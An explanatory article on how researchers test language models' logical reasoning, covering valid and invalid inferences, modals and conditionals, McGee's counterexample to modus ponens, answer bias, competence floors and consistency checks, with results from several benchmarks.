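# Testing AI reasoning with logic and epistemology: consistency, calibrated uncertainty and conceptual errors

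## What logic and epistemology supply to a test of reasoning

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people now use these chatbots for work that depends on reasoning, such as engineering calculations. Researchers who test the models' reasoning borrow many of their standards from two branches of philosophy, logic and epistemology. Logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. Epistemology is the study of knowledge and belief, including how strongly a person should believe something given the evidence. Tests built on these standards let researchers examine how well a model's answers are supported, separately from how many are correct.

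The logic course notes *Philosophy 112* give an example of bad reasoning in which the premises and conclusion are all true: some ducks are birds; no birds are mammals; therefore no ducks are mammals. The first premise covers only some ducks, so both premises would still be true if other ducks were mammals, but the conclusion would be false. If a model is asked whether any ducks are mammals and answers no, it is marked correct, but the mark doesn't show whether the answer came from zoology, a remembered sentence or the faulty argument.

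Models can reach right answers through faulty reasoning. In one case from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a benchmark that mixes logic with arithmetic, a model calculated 26,047 instead of 25,913. The next step was to take the smaller of −69 and a quantity calculated from that figure. Because −69 was far smaller either way, the final answer was still right. The model earned full marks for the answer and 0.6 for the process. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists memorisation, chance correlations and errors that cancel as routes to a correct answer that a final score cannot distinguish from good reasoning. Mondorf and Plank's *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) had already distinguished reasoning performance, which is how often the conclusions are right, from reasoning behaviour, which is how the system reaches them.

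Logicians say that the duck argument is not *valid*. An inference is valid when its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever its non-logical words mean, as Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) explain in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The inference from "A is to the left of B" to "B is to the right of A" is safe, but it is not logically valid because it depends on the meanings of "left" and "right". The inference to "something is to the left of B" is valid because it depends only on the logical word "something". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a *sound* argument as a valid argument whose premises are also true. An open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective adds that the truth or falsehood of an argument's premises and conclusion shows it to be invalid only when the premises are true and the conclusion is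 false. A tester who checks only the answer will therefore miss a bad inference that happens to reach a true conclusion.

Epistemology adds standards for beliefs that are less than certain. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Researchers can ask a model for this number and treat it like any other answer, without deciding whether models have beliefs.

Researchers call the way they get an answer or a probability from a model *elicitation*, which includes the exact wording of the prompt. They may ask for only a yes or no, or ask the model to write out its reasoning first, which is called a *chain of thought*. *Reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o3, are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. None of the 29 models in Holliday and colleagues' main results was a reasoning model, which is one reason not to assume that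 scores from 2024 apply to current models.

### From a rule to a score

Building a test of reasoning starts with choosing a standard. One such standard is the rule against *affirming the consequent*, which means arguing from "if p, then q" and "q" to "p". Testers have to be sure a rule is right before they penalize answers for breaking it, and the usual proof is a counterexample. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) give one in *LogicSkills* that needs only two objects, 0 and 1. Let F be true of 0 alone, let G be true of both, and let *a* name object 1. Then everything that is F is G, and *a* is G, but *a* is not F. For their benchmark, they run such checks with Z3, a program that works out mechanically whether a conclusion follows, which protects the answer key from human error.

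Some rules are less secure. Much earlier work counts "if p, then q" as true whenever p is false, as introductory logic courses do. Holliday and colleagues object that marking answers by this reading would penalise good ones, because it permits the inference from "if the match is struck, it will light" to "if the match is soaked in water and struck, it will light".

The tester next writes one example item by hand. In Holliday and colleagues' example, if Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was too, and Sue was there. The model has to judge whether we can infer that Mary was there. The right answer is no, since Sue may have come without her. A single item is weak evidence, because the model may have seen it in training or may react to an incidental detail. So the team had other language models help draft 19 more versions of each pattern, with aliens and robots in place of wedding guests, and corrected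 the drafts by hand.

Ordinary content also lets a model use knowledge of the world in place of logic. Suppose the premises are that if Rex is a dog then Rex is a mammal, and that Rex is a mammal, and the question is whether Rex must be a dog. The name alone suggests the wrong answer, yes. Invented words remove that cue, and Holliday and colleagues wrote 20 nonsense versions of each pattern for this purpose. Rabern and colleagues generate every sentence twice from the same logical formula, once in English and once in a vocabulary from Lewis Carroll ("All raths are uffish"), so the same answer key works for both. Scores on the two versions were close. Another easy variation is to reverse the order of the premises, which doesn't change the logic.

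The remaining kind of variation is the *minimal pair*, two items that differ only in the feature under test. For the wedding item, swapping the names in the "if" sentence and leaving everything else the same changes the right answer from no to yes.

| Version | Premises | Does this follow? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model item | If Mary was at the wedding, so was Sue. Sue was there. | Mary was there. | No |
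| New content | If the alien went to Mars, the robot went to Jupiter. The robot went to Jupiter. | The alien went to Mars. | No |
| Nonsense words | If the flugel was blimmed, it was zargled. It was zargled. | The flugel was blimmed. | No |
| Premises reversed | Sue was there. If Mary was at the wedding, so was Sue. | Mary was there. | No |
| Minimal pair | If Sue was at the wedding, so was Mary. Sue was there. | Mary was there. | Yes |

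A correct answer to one half of a pair is weak evidence without a correct answer to the other half. In an example from *Position* (2025), a base model (one trained only to continue text) will write "Ann had lunch" both where that conclusion follows and where drawing it affirms the consequent. Pairs are also useful outside logic. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a solvable version and a version made physically impossible by changing a value or assumption. They scored how well models solved the good problems separately from how well they rejected the impossible ones. Separate scoring was useful because the two results could move in opposite directions. When they retested four models with a prompt that offered "flawed" as a reply and asked for the defect, rejection rose significantly in three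 of the models, and solving fell in three.

Their result is close to a general nuisance called *answer bias*, a tendency to say "yes" (or "no") whatever the question. A model that always says no would get every affirming-the-consequent item right. The remedy is to mix valid and invalid items and to look at both error rates. Let *v* be the share of valid inferences that a model accepts and *f* the share of fallacies that it accepts. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

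(*v* + 1 − *f*) / 2,

which comes to one half for a model that always says no and also for one that always says yes. Take invented figures of *v* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.45, and accuracy is 0.75. If a sterner prompt brings these down to 0.75 and 0.25, the model accepts far fewer fallacies and its accuracy is still 0.75. It has become harder to please, and no better at telling good inferences from bad. Something of this sort happened when Holliday and colleagues asked whether a form of argument was "logically valid" instead of whether "we can infer" the conclusion. Some models then accepted fewer fallacies, and some accepted fewer valid inferences too. Replacing "infer" with "deduce" or "conclude" made hardly any difference.

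The tester then collects and scores the answers. A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so Holliday and colleagues asked each question repeatedly, stopping after ten identical replies in a row (five for the more expensive models) or after 20 replies in total. The result for each question is therefore a frequency. They also ran the whole set with and without a chain of thought.

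Questions of the form "does this follow?" avoid the duck problem because the model has to judge the inference itself. They reveal less about how a model reasons when it works on a problem of its own. Testing that requires marking the model's working. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses five automatic judges to do this. One checks the final answer, and the other four check for particular faults, such as inferring a general inequality from a few trial numbers. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five.

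Another approach is to have models grade solutions. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) spoiled the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems but kept the answers. They left out a premise, shuffled the steps, deleted a step or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models graded these solutions, along with controls whose reasoning and answer were both good or both bad. A grader that only checks the answer will do well on the controls and badly on the spoiled solutions. Even the best model gave a passing grade to about one in six of these.

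Items like these are hard to write cleanly. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution is that he must have 20 trucks because 20 is the number that fits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. Sun and colleagues count that as a failure, but the case seems closer than they allow. Despite its pompous vocabulary, the solution includes the observation that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which is a fair check of the answer, though not a derivation.

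Marking every step can also overstate how much errors matter, because a wrong step affects the conclusion only if the conclusion depends on it. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label each step in chains of thought about a given text. Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, but the team had picked the chains for difficulty, so this is not a general rate. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps the links between steps, found that about four in five wrong steps in reasoning models' chains never connect to the final answer.

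### Tests with and without an answer key

All the scores above depend on someone knowing the right answer. Logic supplies the answer to the wedding item, while the answer to a factual question depends on facts about the world. Testing a model's confidence also requires knowing such facts, because the tester must know which claims are true to check whether those the model makes with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time.

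Other tests need only several answers from the same model. A tester can ask whether Mary's presence follows from the two premises and, separately, whether Sue might have come alone given those premises. If the model answers yes to both, the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong without having to work out which. The same method works for credences. If a model puts the probability that Sue came at 0.6 and the probability that Mary and Sue both came at 0.7, the two numbers are inconsistent whoever actually came, because Sue came in every case where both did.

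Checking consistency is most useful where experts disagree about the correct answers. Holliday and colleagues give this example: either Fido the dog is inside or he must be in the garden; it is not the case that he must be in the garden; so he is inside. Philosophers dispute whether this inference is valid, since a person with no idea where Fido is could accept both premises without concluding that he is inside. A variant replaces the second premise with "Fido might not be in the garden". Anyone who accepts the original inference, and accepts that "might not" implies "not must", has to accept the variant too, because its new premise implies the old one. Some GPT-4 models accepted the original inference and the implication but rejected the variant, which is inconsistent whether or not the original inference is valid.

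Consistency tests still require logic, because the tester has to know which answers contradict each other. A model can also pass them when all its answers are wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on tasks from a graduate economics exam and measured accuracy separately from how often a model gave the same answer across five attempts. Adding an irrelevant passage to the question lowered accuracy by thirteen percentage points but left repeatability largely unchanged.

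### Who does the work

Much of the published testing comes from universities, and it can be cheap. Holliday (Berkeley), Mandelkern (New York University) and Zhang (MIT) took their inference patterns from the philosophy and linguistics literature and spent about $3,000 on access to the models. Rabern worked with two language-technology researchers at LMU Munich.

AI companies also employ philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), a list on a news site for the profession, names Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind. In July 2026 the site added that Harvey Lederman was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". Few of these jobs seem to involve logic tests, judging by Observer's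 descriptions of them. Askell and Carlsmith work on Claude's character, Gabriel leads DeepMind's efforts on AI and morality, and Henry Shevlin, a recent hire there, works on machine consciousness and people's relationships with AI. Cycorp has an older tradition that is closer to logic. The company has spent decades writing common sense into a database in the notation of predicate logic. Tim O'Keefe, who once worked there, recalls in the comments on Daily Nous that the firm really cared about skill at putting chains of reasoning into that notation.

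Samuel Elgin describes a third kind of work in the same comments, light consultancy for AI firms that want their models to reason more rigorously. He presents a philosophical dilemma, usually a moral one, and asks the model what we ought to do and why. After a short exchange in which he presses the model on the weak points of its argument, he writes up what went well and badly for the firm. Another commenter replied that she does the same. An expert working this way can find faults that no yes-or-no item would expose, such as an unstated premise that the argument needs. But Elgin mentions no nonsense versions or minimal pairs, and a write-up for the firm gives outsiders nothing to check.

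The Economist made larger claims for philosophy in a June 2026 article, which also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*. In it, Jörg Noller, a philosopher in Munich, says that models trained in the Socratic method, which uses a sequence of questions to expose contradictions, are less sycophantic. He recommends Socrates' awareness of his own ignorance as a remedy for overconfidence. Gabriel credits efforts to instil that humility with an industry-wide decline in hallucinations, the false statements that models generate, and calls philosophy lessons "a powerful mechanism" for improving long chains of thought.

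Gabriel is a senior philosopher at one of the laboratories in question, and the article cites no study or figure to support his claim. A decline across the industry could not settle the matter, because companies change many things between models. A better test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the philosophical material and one without, on the same factual questions. It would count refusals to answer separately, because otherwise a model that had only learned to say "I don't know" more often would look like one that had learned to tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

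## Telling valid inferences from invalid ones

The simplest logic tests give a model one or two short premises and ask whether a conclusion follows. Most of the patterns come from introductory courses. For example, one premise might be "if the power is out, the fridge is off". Adding "the power is out" lets us infer that the fridge is off (*modus ponens*), and adding "the fridge is on" lets us infer that the power is not out (*modus tollens*). Two fallacies look similar. *Affirming the consequent* goes from "the fridge is off" to "the power is out", and *denying the antecedent* goes from "the power is not out" to "the fridge is on". An unplugged fridge is a counterexample to both, because it is off while the power is on, and the "if" sentence is still true. Another pattern, *disjunctive syllogism*, works by elimination. If the keys are in the coat or in the car, and they are not in the car,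 then they are in the coat.

Fewer people have practised the inference patterns that contain *epistemic modals*, words such as "might" and "must" when they describe what the evidence leaves open or settles. (The same words can also express permission and duty, as in "you must leave".) On the standard account, which Mandelkern explains in *Modals and conditionals*, "The keys must be in the car" is true if the keys are in the car in every possibility that fits the evidence, and "The keys might be in the car" is true if they are there in at least one.

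| Premise | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The keys might not be in the car. | It is not the case that the keys must be in the car. | Yes |
| It is not the case that the keys must be in the car. | The keys might not be in the car. | Yes |
| The keys must be in the coat or in the car. | Either they must be in the coat or they must be in the car. | No |
| The keys might be in the coat and they might be in the car. | The keys might be in the coat and in the car at once. | No |

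To see why the last two fail, suppose the evidence leaves exactly two possibilities open: the keys are in the coat, or they are in the car. Then they must be in one place or the other, but they needn't be in the coat and they needn't be in the car. They might be in either place, but they can't be in both.

### Twenty-nine models in 2024

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models on all of these patterns, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. Their main score covers only patterns that logicians agree are valid or agree are invalid. These are the ones above and one-premise relatives of the two fallacies, such as inferring "if q, then p" from "if p, then q". To check that 20 instances of each pattern were enough, they compared how often each model answered yes to the ordinary and the nonsense versions. The two rates had a correlation of 0.85, so the models were responding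 mostly to the argument's form and only partly to its content.

Guessing would score 50%. When the models had to answer with only yes or no, the best, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 89.5%. The table shows some of the models' scores, in percent, with and without a chain of thought.

| Model | Yes or no only | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.2 | 91.5 |
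| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.7 | 88.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.0 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.2 | 70.3 |

Writing out the reasoning helped the weaker models most, and several of them then did as well as the best models. Giving the models a few solved examples about "and" and "or" first made no significant difference on average, which suggests that the models already understood the task but were getting the logic wrong.

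A model can average near 90% and still nearly always get one pattern of inference wrong, which the average alone would not show. Almost all the models, including the best, accepted the table's two invalid inferences about the keys. They mostly handled the step between "might not" and "not must" correctly, so they were not simply confused by modal words.

The scores also correlated with three popular measures of general ability: the Chatbot Arena ratings (0.81), MMLU, which tests subject knowledge (0.85), and GSM8K, which tests school mathematics (0.75). Holliday and colleagues take this as support for a link between logical and general ability. The correlations are weak evidence of a causal link, because the 29 models range from very small to very large, and large models tend to do better at most things.

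### Three answers that cannot all be right

The patterns become harder when "must" appears inside a longer premise, as in the argument about Fido the dog, a disjunctive syllogism with "must" added. Several GPT-4 models gave inconsistent answers. They accepted the version whose second premise says "not must" and rejected the one that says "might not", but also accepted that "might not" implies "not must".

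These answers came from separate conversations, and a model has no access in one conversation to its answers in another. Holliday and colleagues therefore asked the leading models all three questions in a single conversation, in each of the six possible orders. The answers still often contradicted one another, and how often depended heavily on the order of the questions. Chain-of-thought prompts did not remove the inconsistency.

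The same thing happened with modus tollens. Take the premise "if Mary was at the wedding, then Sue must have been at the wedding". Some models inferred Mary's absence from "it's not the case that Sue must have been at the wedding" but not from "Sue might not have been at the wedding", although they treated the two phrases as equivalent elsewhere. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise. The "not must" premise denies the second half of the "if" sentence word for word, so the argument looks like textbook modus tollens. The "might not" premise means the same but doesn't match that wording. This explanation fits both the Fido and the wedding results, though no experiment in the study tests it directly.

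A model's answers would conflict even if it read "must" as a word about duty, as long as it read the word the same way each time.

### What "if" means

The answer key for sentences with "if" depends on what "if" means. Introductory logic courses teach the *material conditional* reading, on which "if p, then q" is false when p is true and q is false, and true otherwise.

Read materially, "if the match is struck, it will light" means only that the match won't be both struck and unlit. It follows that if the match is soaked and struck, it will light, since a soaked match that is struck is still struck. Ordinary speakers accept the first sentence and reject the second, and they seem right to. *Contraposition*, the step from "if p, then q" to "if not q, then not p", has the same problem. It would take us from "if it's raining, it's not raining hard" to "if it's raining hard, it's not ...".

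Probabilities make the mismatch easy to measure. Suppose a fair coin has a 10% chance of being flipped. How likely is it that if someone flips it, it will land heads? The natural answer is 50%. But the material conditional is true if nobody flips the coin (90%) or if someone flips it and it lands heads (5%), so its probability is 95%. That probability would rise if a flip became less likely, even though the chance of a flip doesn't affect how the coin lands.

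The usual defence is that such sentences are true but misleading to say, and that our reluctance comes from conversational norms. Mandelkern replies with an example about an animal called Patch. If the conditional is material, "it's not the case that, if Patch is a rabbit, she is a rodent" implies that Patch is a rabbit. Nobody would draw that conclusion, because rabbits aren't rodents, which makes the sentence true whatever Patch is. Conversational norms explain why people read extra information into a sentence much better than they explain why people refuse to draw a conclusion that follows from it.

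Mandelkern, who co-wrote the 2024 tests, describes the material reading as largely a dead end. This is a common view, but he names Paul Grice, Frank Jackson and Timothy Williamson as prominent defenders of the material reading. The choice of reading affects scores, because the models in the 2024 study largely rejected both contraposition and the inference about the soaked match.

Later evidence also suggests that models don't interpret "if" as the material conditional. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, asked two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models to rate 144 "if" sentences set in everyday scenes. Ratings rose with the probability of the second half of the sentence given the first. Most of the models also gave lower ratings when the two halves were unrelated, as in "if Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". People show both patterns more consistently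 than the models do.

### A counterexample to modus ponens

McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argued that even modus ponens, which seems the safest rule for an answer key to rely on, has exceptions. Before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe that if a Republican wins, then if it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson. They also had good reason to believe that a Republican will win. But they had no reason to believe that if it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson, because Carter would surely win if Reagan lost.

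Holliday and colleagues tested models on a basketball version. The Lakers are the favourites, the Warriors are close behind, and the Celtics are a long way back. No other team has a realistic chance. So if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. And the Warriors probably won't win. The question is whether it follows that, if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics probably will.

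Suppose the Lakers have a 50% chance of winning, the Warriors 40% and the Celtics 10%. The first premise is certain, and the second has a probability of 60%. But the Celtics win in only a fifth of the cases in which the Lakers lose, so the conclusion has a probability of 20%. The inference therefore leads from one certain and one likely premise to an unlikely conclusion, which a valid inference should not do. On the material reading, the conclusion means only that the Lakers or the Celtics will win. That has the same 60% probability as the second premise, so the puzzle disappears.

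The models that did best elsewhere all accepted the inference when they had to answer yes or no directly. Using chains of thought helped substantially, but most of the best models still accepted it surprisingly often. Here too, they seem to have extended a rule from simple sentences to complicated ones. McGee suggested that logicians had made the same mistake by generalising from sentences with only one "if", for which he thought modus ponens was safe.

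His counterexample matters beyond elections because modus ponens conflicts with another attractive rule, *exportation*, which goes from "if p and q, then r" to "if p, then if q, then r". Exportation seems harmless. For example, it goes from "if the Warriors don't win and the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will" to "if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will". The conflict takes three steps to derive, with p ⊃ q standing for the material conditional.

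1. The sentences p ⊃ q and p together entail q. So "if p ⊃ q and p, then q" is a logical truth.
2. By exportation, "if p ⊃ q, then if p, then q" is also a logical truth.
3. By modus ponens, anyone who accepts p ⊃ q can now infer "if p, then q".

So the material conditional implies the ordinary one. Modus ponens gives the reverse implication, since it rules out a true "if p, then q" with p true and q false. The two conditionals are then equivalent, and the soaked match example is a problem again. Anyone who rejects the material reading has to restrict modus ponens or exportation, or give up one of the background assumptions.

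Philosophers disagree about which principle to give up. Mandelkern explains that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis keep modus ponens and give up exportation. For Stalnaker, "if p, then q" is true when q holds in the nearest possible situation in which p holds. In the basketball case, the nearest situation in which the Warriors don't win is presumably one in which the Lakers do. From there, the nearest situation in which the Lakers don't win may be one in which the Warriors do. The first premise is then false, so the argument doesn't start from true premises. McGee had already objected that this account has an awkward consequence. Applied after Reagan's victory, it implies that if he had lost, then a Republican winner would still have been Reagan. Angelika Kratzer's theory, which is influential in linguistics, treats an "if" clause as narrowing the possibilities that a later "must" or "probably"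 ranges over. This makes exportation valid and modus ponens invalid.

*Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (Lo Guercio and Rubin, 2024) surveys several other replies that try to explain the counterexample away. E. J. Lowe held that the argument isn't modus ponens, because the inner "if" of the first premise is material while the "if" of the conclusion is not. Roy Sorensen replied that the conclusion may be true but wrong to assert. Justin Bledin holds that anyone who fully accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, but that good reasons for the premises need not be good reasons for the conclusion.

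Lo Guercio and Rubin's own reply depends on how the words "a Republican" are read. If the second premise means that some Republican or other will win, they find the argument acceptable. But the polls encourage hearers to take it as a remark about Reagan. The words "if it's not Reagan who wins" in the conclusion then suggest that the speaker doesn't know whether Reagan will win, which clashes with what the speaker has just claimed. They argue that rewording the premise doesn't avoid the problem. It still seems harder to apply their account to the basketball question, which asks about likelihoods and gives the odds from the start, because nobody in that story has claimed to know that the Lakers will win.

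This makes the basketball question fairer than the dispute behind it suggests. McGee would answer no, since he thinks the inference is invalid. Bledin's view seems to allow the same answer, because the premise about the Warriors is only likely and nobody fully accepts it. The material reading gives the clearest case for yes, but the models' answers about the soaked match suggest that they don't use it. A model that rejects the soaked match inference and accepts the basketball one isn't following any one of these theories very well.

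One way to test a disputed pattern fairly is to ask about something that rival theories agree on. Another is to keep such patterns out of the main score, as Holliday and colleagues did, and look for combinations of answers that no theory allows. This still requires knowing the theories. Many models accepted the step from "John might clean his room or go to the lecture" to "John might clean his room and John might go to the lecture". Far fewer accepted it when the premise was "John might clean his room or he might go to the lecture". Some linguists defend exactly this pair of verdicts. But most of the models also treated the two premises as equivalent, which is hard to reconcile with accepting the step from only one of them.

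### "Probably" and the competence floor

A newer test extends this work to "probably" and to models from 2026. For *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) wrote 14,320 prompts and put them to 29 models, among them Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and several sizes of Google's Gemma 4. The prompts cover thirteen patterns. Ten are valid on the authors' key, such as this one: if Savir is going to the party, then Ashwin is going; Savir is probably going; so Ashwin is probably going. Three are invalid: from "might" to "probably", from "probably" to "certainly", and from "probably p" and "probably q" to "probably both". The last is tempting, but two independent events that each have a probability of 60% will both happen only 36% of the time. (Repeated over many tickets, the same step leads to the lottery paradox.)

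Unequal numbers of valid and invalid patterns make answer bias a serious problem. Suppose a tester asks about each of the thirteen patterns once, in the form "Is it true that...?" A model that always says yes gets the ten valid ones right and scores 77%, without any logic at all. Hasan and colleagues therefore report a *competence floor*. They work out a model's accuracy separately on questions where yes is right and on questions where no is right, and keep the lower figure:

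floor = min(accuracy where "yes" is right, accuracy where "no" is right).

A model that always says yes scores 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so its floor, the lower of the two scores, is 0%. Random guessing gives a floor of about 50%, and perfect reasoning gives 100%.

They also asked every question in a negated form, such as "Is it false that...?", which reverses the right answer, so that the right answer isn't tied to the type of pattern. Over the whole set, only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. The highest was 0.675, for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, got 55% of the answers right by saying yes to nearly everything, but its floor was 0.095.

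The detailed figures are more mixed than this result, which sounds like a general failure of logic. The first two columns below cover only the affirmative questions, those with no negation in the question itself.

| Model | Valid inferences accepted (%) | Invalid inferences rejected (%) | Floor over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 98.0 | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 64.8 | 0.642 |
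| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 0.570 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5 | 50.4 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 88.7 | 0.455 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 99.7 | 3.0 | 0.095 |

On these plainer questions, Gemma 4 31B made very few mistakes, and Opus 4.7 was right almost nine times in ten on both kinds of inference. Sonnet 4.6 accepted about a third of the fallacies, and the small Qwen model showed almost pure answer bias. Leaving out the negated questions raises the number of models that clear 0.5 only from nine to ten of the 29, so the failure is real for many models. But the best models can do the task, and the negated questions lower their floors.

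The table also shows a limit of the floor. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 67% of the valid inferences and rejected 89% of the fallacies, so it was telling them apart. Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance on both. Yet Llama has the slightly higher floor, because its errors are evenly spread and GPT-5.4-mini did badly on the negated questions. The floor is good at exposing a model that gives one answer to everything, but a floor below 0.5 doesn't show that a model can't tell valid inferences from invalid ones. Testers should therefore publish the rates behind it.

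### When the wording changes the question

The largest effects in the study came from how the question expressed negation. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that...?" The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 got 78% right with the "in-" forms and 14% with "not". Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by 61 percentage points. Average accuracy across all the models fell from 52% to 34%, although four small models did slightly better with "not".

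These are probably not errors of logic. In English, "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" often invites agreement, and a person who answers yes usually means that it is correct. The answer key takes yes to mean that it is *not* correct. Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 24% of the questions with "in-" and 85% of those with "not", which is roughly what one would expect if it read the "not" questions as invitations to agree. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest that it confuses the models. But a model could read the question in the ordinary conversational way, reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

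This also affects the main results, because one of the five question forms in the main set was "Does it follow that...?", negated as "Does it not follow that...?" Gemma 4 31B, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower on "does it not follow" than on the other negated questions. Leaving out that pair raises Gemma 4 31B's overall accuracy from 82% to 90%.

Some of the premises have a similar problem. The team tested the step from two "probablys" to "probably both" with two kinds of story. In one, two people will each probably be at a party. In the other, Savir will probably attend the event and will probably give a presentation. Sonnet 4.6 rejected the inference 96% of the time in the party story and 56% of the time in the presentation story. For Qwen 3 14B, the rates were 100% and 4%. The logical form is the same, so the answer key marks every yes as a fallacy. But most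 readers will assume that the presentation is at the event, so Savir can't give it without attending. If he will probably give it, then he will probably do both. An item meant to test form should use two events that have no such connection. "Savir must be at the party" is also risky because it could mean that he is obliged to go, which doesn't imply that he probably will.

Hasan and colleagues checked whether disputed logic explains their results. They rescored the models without two of the valid patterns that a competent reasoner could contest. One is the step from "if Savir goes, Ashwin goes" to "Ashwin is at least as likely to go as Savir". Nine models still scored above 0.5, and ten did when they counted only the three fallacies and the four most basic valid patterns. Rescoring takes little work, and it shows that disagreements about theory don't explain the difference between the good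 models and the bad ones. It can't correct for an ambiguous question, because the same question forms appear in every pattern.

### Models that reason before they answer

Neither the 2024 scores nor those on "probably" show how reasoning models perform when given time to reason. For models with public weights, Hasan and colleagues scored the first word of the answer. They switched off the chain of thought in Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 and set OpenAI's GPT-oss models to their lowest level of reasoning. Their figures for these models measure something like a snap judgement, which is useful because many applications need quick answers. Holliday and colleagues' published results don't cover OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that came out after they submitted the paper, but they have added its answers to their public repository.

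Models that reason at length may do better. In 2024, telling models to think step by step raised some models' scores by more than twenty points, but the Fido contradictions remained and the best models still made the basketball inference. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It tested models on well-known mathematics and logic puzzles that had been altered to make the answers trivial. Models, including newer ones trained to think before answering, did very well on the originals but tended to fail the easy versions, often in ways that suggested they were recalling the originals. They could solve other problems that needed the same logic.

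That resembles the way models in 2024 applied modus tollens to sentences where it may not hold, though the puzzles are a different task and were given to models from 2025. A direct test would give current reasoning models the "not must" and "might not" pairs and the basketball question, with reasoning switched on. The researchers' experience suggests using new team names and stories, because the originals have been public since 2024, and avoiding questions that begin "Is it not...?"

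## Consistency between answers

A set of answers is *consistent* if they could all be true together. Suppose someone asks a model whether Marie Curie was born before Albert Einstein, and the model correctly says yes. If the model also says yes when asked in a separate conversation whether Einstein was born before Curie, its answers are inconsistent because they can't both be true.

A model's answers can be consistent but wrong. If it believes Einstein was older than Curie, it will wrongly answer no to "Was Curie older than Einstein?" and yes to "Was Einstein older than Curie?", but the two answers are compatible. A model that says yes to everything will give the same answer when a tester repeats or rewords the first question, but it will contradict itself when the tester swaps the names. Researchers use "consistency" for giving the same answer to a repeated question, giving the same answer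 to a reworded one, and giving compatible answers to related questions, so it helps to check which of these a study measured.

### What a contradiction proves

As with the earlier questions about Mary and Sue, a tester can catch this error without an answer key. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method for questions whose answers nobody knows. Their rules have the form

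if P(x₁, …, xₙ), then Q(y₁, …, yₙ),

where the x's are questions and the y's are the correct answers. In the Curie example, P is that one question swaps the names in the other, and Q is that exactly one of the correct answers is yes. If the questions satisfy P but the model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one answer is wrong. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing.

The best chess programs play so much better than people that people can't say whether a program has evaluated a position correctly, but they can check whether its evaluations are consistent. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win, so the program's rating shouldn't change either. Fluri and colleagues gave 200,000 such positions to the program Leela Chess Zero in several orientations. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1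 (a win). Its ratings of the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. Even a beginner could spot these larger errors. The team also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to decide on bail, and it sometimes granted bail only after they added a crime to the suspect's record.

A contradiction between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested models on judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its result. Each model answered detailed questions about the trial, from which fixed rules derived a verdict, and also gave a verdict directly. In one area of the assessment, GPT-5.1's direct verdict was right and the derived one wrong in 183 cases, and the reverse happened in 18. In another area, only the direct verdict was right in 91 cases, and only the derived one in 196.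 Always trusting either kind of verdict would often have meant picking the wrong one.

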